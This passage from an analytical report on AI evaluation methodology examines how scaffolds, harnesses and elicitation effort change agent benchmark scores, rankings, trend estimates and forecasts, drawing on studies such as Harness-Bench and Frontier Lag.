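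Levels change more with the setup than rankings or trends do. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. It solved about 33% of the tasks. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%, so the simple scaffold's score underestimated what a specialist could get from the model by at least 29 percentage points.

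### Predicting scores and ranks in an unseen scaffold

The best-known evidence that rankings hold up better comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which tested whether evaluators could save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks. The study covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, and it counts a model in a particular scaffold as an agent. Ndzomga chose a subset of tasks from some agents' results, then used the other agents' results on that subset to predict their scores and ranks on the whole benchmark. One test left out a single agent at a time, and another left out every agent in one scaffold.

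| | One agent left out | One scaffold left out |
|---|---|---|
| Score prediction ($R^2$), best selection method | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Score prediction ($R^2$), average over methods | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation, best selection method | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Rank correlation, average over methods | 0.91 | 0.87 |

An $R^2$ or a rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction. In an unseen scaffold, the score predictions became much worse, but the predicted order was almost as accurate, and the best methods still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. The "best" rows somewhat overstate performance because they use whichever method did best on each benchmark, chosen after the results were known. Ndzomga recommends keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents' attempts solved, a simple rule that needs no such choice. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on the benchmarks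 where it was usable, and the rank correlation for unseen scaffolds still averaged 0.93.

Ndzomga did not test whether models keep their order when the scaffold changes. Each agent runs in the same scaffold on the subset and on the full benchmark. Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points in one scaffold and loses by 10 in another. A good subset would reproduce both orders and have a perfect rank correlation with the full benchmark, even though the models had swapped places. The subset's tasks also count towards the full score, which accounts for some of the correlation. Seven of the eight benchmarks have only two scaffolds each, and Terminal-Bench has 23 of the 33 scaffolds.

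Ndzomga also argues that rankings are more defensible than levels because shifting or stretching a scale leaves the order unchanged. That is true when the same change applies to every model, but a scaffold that suits one model and hampers another can change their order.

### Ten models in seven harnesses

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in each of seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or repairing software. Programs check the files the agent leaves behind and give partial credit for each completed part. The table shows mean scores for six of the models in five of the harnesses.

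| Model | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Goose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 73.1 | 71.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3 | 64.8 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.7 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 64.3 | 66.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.0 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 58.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.7 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 58.3 | 25.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest score in six of the seven harnesses. The order of the models below it varies much more. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro beats GLM-5.3-Flash by 4.7 points in Codex but trails it by 4.7 points in OpenClaw.

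Some interactions between model and harness are large. Kimi-K3 in Claude Code scored 7 points less than expected from the separate averages for that model and harness, and Qwen in Goose scored about 24 points less. Goose has no tool for reading text files, and Yao and colleagues found that Qwen kept trying to call one anyway, while other models read the files through the command line. These calls can't fully explain Qwen's shortfall, because they appeared on only 33 of the 261 tasks inspected. In some other runs, Qwen worked out the key decisions but never wrote its plan to a file.

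An interaction also depends on which other models are in the grid. GLM-5.3-Flash in Goose seems to do 4.6 points better than expected, but Qwen's scores lower the Goose average, and without Qwen the difference is only 1.9 points.

Yao and colleagues then tested whether matching harnesses to models improves results. They used some of the tasks to choose either a single harness for all ten models or a separate one for each model, and compared the two policies on the remaining tasks. Choosing separately raised the share of tasks with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points, but changed the mean score by no more than 0.14 points in either direction.

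Across the full set of tasks, the ten models average 68.5 when each uses its highest-scoring harness and 67.4 when all use OpenCode. That 1.1-point advantage almost disappeared on new tasks, so most of it probably came from picking the highest of several noisy scores. Among these seven harnesses, using a well-chosen shared one therefore lowers the models' average score very little, although a badly chosen one can severely lower a single model's score, as Goose did for Qwen.

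### Do closely matched models explain the disagreement?

The ten models form 45 pairs. Based on the published scores, the next table shows how often the model that scored higher in a given harness also has the higher average over all seven harnesses.

| Difference between the two averages | Pairs | Comparisons in the same order as the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 points | 21 | 65% |
| About 3 points or more | 24 | 96% |

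All 21 close pairs change order in at least one harness. They keep their order 65% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The better-separated pairs almost always keep their order, and four of the six exceptions come from one pair, Gemma and Qwen.

Many of the swaps in rank between models with close scores may not be due to the harness. Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, and their 95% intervals for two differences in mean score extend about 3.5 points either way. A change from a 1-point lead to a 1-point deficit is well within that range.

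The rates at which models earn full credit fit the same explanation. The models' average full-credit rates span about 6 percentage points, compared with 18 points for their mean scores, so the models are harder to separate on this measure. Five models have the highest full-credit rate in at least one harness.

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from how closely matched the agents were. When agents' scores are spread widely, many pairs are far apart, so the rank correlation stays high even if neighbours swap places. In a ranking of 100 agents, having 10% of pairs in the wrong order would mean 495 misordered pairs, quite possibly including the few at the top that readers care about most. The rest of the conflict arises because Ndzomga changed the tasks, while Yao and colleagues changed the harness.

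The lead a model needs to keep its rank in a different scaffold depends on how strongly models and scaffolds interact, so no fixed number of points is enough in every case. On the 26 Harness-Bench tasks that involve images or other non-text material, GPT-5.6 Terra led Kimi-K3 by 42 points in Codex and trailed it by 22 in OpenClaw. In Starace's GAIA study, Claude Opus 4.7 went from 21 points behind GPT-5.5 to 6 points ahead, although the two scaffolds also had different tools. Reversals this large are hard to explain as noise between closely matched models. Agreement between scaffolds also varies widely by benchmark, as the inter-scaffold reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.85 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard suggest. A 3-point lead was usually enough to preserve the order of two models on Harness-Bench's general tasks, but a 20-point lead was not enough on GAIA.

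### When the gap changes over time

A trend can be wrong even if evaluators treat all models from the same year alike. For example, if the average ceiling of the leading models rises by 10 points a year while evaluators get better at elicitation, the average measured score will rise by more than 10 points a year.

| Year | Average ceiling | Average gap | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 15 | 45 |
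| 1 | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 5 | 75 |

Measured scores rise 15 points a year, and 5 of those points come from the shrinking gap between measured scores and the ceiling. Only 5 points of the gap remain. If it closes in year 3 and the ceiling keeps rising at the same rate, measured progress will then drop to 10 points a year, and readers may wrongly report that AI progress has slowed.

Because a gap cannot fall below zero, it distorts short trends more than long ones. A gap that starts at 15 points can add at most 7.5 points a year to a two-year trend and 1.5 points a year to a ten-year trend.

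The error can also make progress look too slow. If the gap grew from 5 points to 15 over the two years, measured scores would rise from 55 to 65, half the true gain. This could happen when evaluators keep an old token limit while newer models become better at using long budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues found on FrontierMath.

### Reasoning models and the faster rise since 2024

Epoch AI reports that the best score on the ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. It fitted two joined straight lines to the 17 models, released between December 2021 and December 2025, that had the highest ECI when they came out. The 90% interval for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and developers' growing use of reinforcement learning.

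Part of the faster rise may come from a shrinking elicitation gap. Reasoning models do by default some of what evaluators once had to request in a prompt. If evaluators tested older models with weak prompts, those models had an elicitation gap that newer ones lack, and the index would rise faster than attainable performance. But training a model to reason can also improve it in ways that no prompt could have achieved with its predecessor, in which case the faster trend reflects a real rise in attainable performance.

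Epoch AI does not test whether elicitation caused the steeper slope, so the question remains open. By November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro took the lead, the steeper slope had added about 11.5 ECI points beyond the earlier trend. Extended thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's ECI by 4.4 points. By a rough calculation, even if all of that gain counted as elicitation, and the leading models of early 2024 had missed out on a gain of the same size, it would account for a little over a third of the extra rise.

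The timing leaves it unclear whether reasoning models started the acceleration. The 90% interval for the date of the break ends in August 2024, and OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, that September. This counts somewhat against reasoning models having started the acceleration, though they could have sustained it. But the date is estimated from few data points, and Epoch AI did not compare its two-line fit with a smooth curve. Epoch AI also cites a similar acceleration in METR's time horizons and dates it to October 2024, which would fit reasoning models better.

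Evaluators could test whether elicitation caused part of the acceleration by rerunning leading models from 2023 and early 2024 with careful step-by-step prompts, several attempts and good tools, then refitting the index. If the old models gained more ECI points than the new ones did from similar effort, elicitation was part of the cause. The test would be worthwhile because the index's external results come from varied scaffolds, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, and these may not have stayed equally good over the years.

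### Forecasts with low and high elicitation

A forecast that extends a trend in benchmark scores also extends any trend in the gap between those scores and what models could achieve with better elicitation. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues made this visible by publishing separate low- and high-elicitation forecasts for January 2026. They extended the trend in leading models' Chatbot Arena ratings, then used an S-shaped curve to convert each rating into a benchmark score. For low elicitation, they fitted the curve only to results from their own simple scaffold. For high elicitation, they added the best results from public leaderboards.

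| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | No forecast |

The forecasts that assume high and low elicitation differ by 33 points for software repair (SWE-bench Verified) and by 11 for cybersecurity (Cybench). Pimpale and colleagues think the second difference is smaller because people had put far less work into eliciting performance on Cybench. If so, the two high forecasts assume very uneven effort, and their average would reflect that unevenness. Assuming low rather than high elicitation also moved the expected date of a 90% score on SWE-bench Verified from March 2026 to January 2028.

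On SWE-bench Verified, the high forecast was 6 to 8 points too high. *Frontier Lag* cites a published score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and the top score on the leaderboard that Xu and colleagues analysed was 79.2%. The miss is roughly in line with the method's typical error of 9.5 points on older benchmarks. Neither score tests the low forecast, because that would require running a 2026 model in the 2025 scaffold.

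Faulty tasks may partly explain why the forecast was too high. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that scores could reach 100%, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%. If nobody could solve the faulty tasks, reducing the forecast proportionally would give about 78% to 83%. Pimpale and colleagues had warned instead that their forecasts might be too low, because they did not account for models that use much more computation while answering.

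### A new scaffold in the middle of a series

A series of scores can also jump when evaluators improve their setup. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI released a major upgrade of its SWE-bench Verified evaluation, with a new scaffold, computing environments and token limits. It reran key models and reports that their performance improved significantly, but does not give the size of the gain. Because all three changes were made at once, the higher scores do not show which part of the old setup had limited the models' performance.

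Epoch AI gave the new evaluation a new version number, 2.0.0, and its default graph now shows only results from that version onwards. This keeps the jump in scores from looking like progress in AI, but it also shortens the series and leaves out any older model that Epoch AI did not rerun. Epoch AI made two smaller updates within a day and another in March, but continued the series because it did not expect them to affect scores.

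Evaluators who want a longer series can run some older models in both setups and publish both scores. Adding the average gain to every other old score is unreliable because gains differ between models. If three models gained 4, 9 and 15 points from a new scaffold (invented numbers), adding 9 points to a fourth model's score could be wrong by 5 or 6. Mixing old and new results in one aggregate would also distort comparisons, because the scores of rerun models would understate their capability by less than the other scores do, and people are more likely to rerun recent or popular models.

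### Outdated models in published research

Academic papers also distort the picture of progress by testing models that are no longer the best available. *Frontier Lag* measures this gap in ECI points, comparing the models tested in each paper with the strongest model publicly available at the time. An earlier version covered 4,766 papers and found a median lag of 10.85 points. The September 2026 revision covers 12,668 papers and finds a median of 10.45.

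This lag depends on which model researchers tested, not on how well they elicited it. If they test a model with an ECI of 140 when the leader has 150, the lag is 10 points however well or badly they elicited the model. If they test the leader with a careless prompt, the lag is zero, but the elicitation gap may be large. The audit separates the age of the tested model, the choice of a weaker version from the same family, and the failure to report the setup. The ECI figure reflects only the first two. On reporting, the audit found that 21.2% of full-text articles about reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

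The size of the lag is also less certain than the large sample suggests. Only 18.4% of full-text papers give the evaluation date, so the audit estimated it for most. Among the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with an ECI score, the median lag is 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates tend to be too late, or researchers who report dates also tend to test newer models.

The audit multiplies several such losses, including those from weaker models, missing tools and poorer scaffolds, to illustrate how they might combine, which leaves about 12% of the leading model's performance. By the audit's own account, four of the factors mix a change of setup with a change of model, so the 12% does not measure how much poor elicitation would lower a single model's performance.

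A growing lag between the leading models and those tested in published studies distorts a trend, as a growing elicitation gap does. *Frontier Lag* estimates that this lag increases by about 4 ECI points a year. If the leading models improve by 15 points a year, the models in a typical paper improve by only about 11. Someone who followed AI through published studies would therefore underestimate the pace of improvement, even if every researcher had elicited the tested models perfectly.
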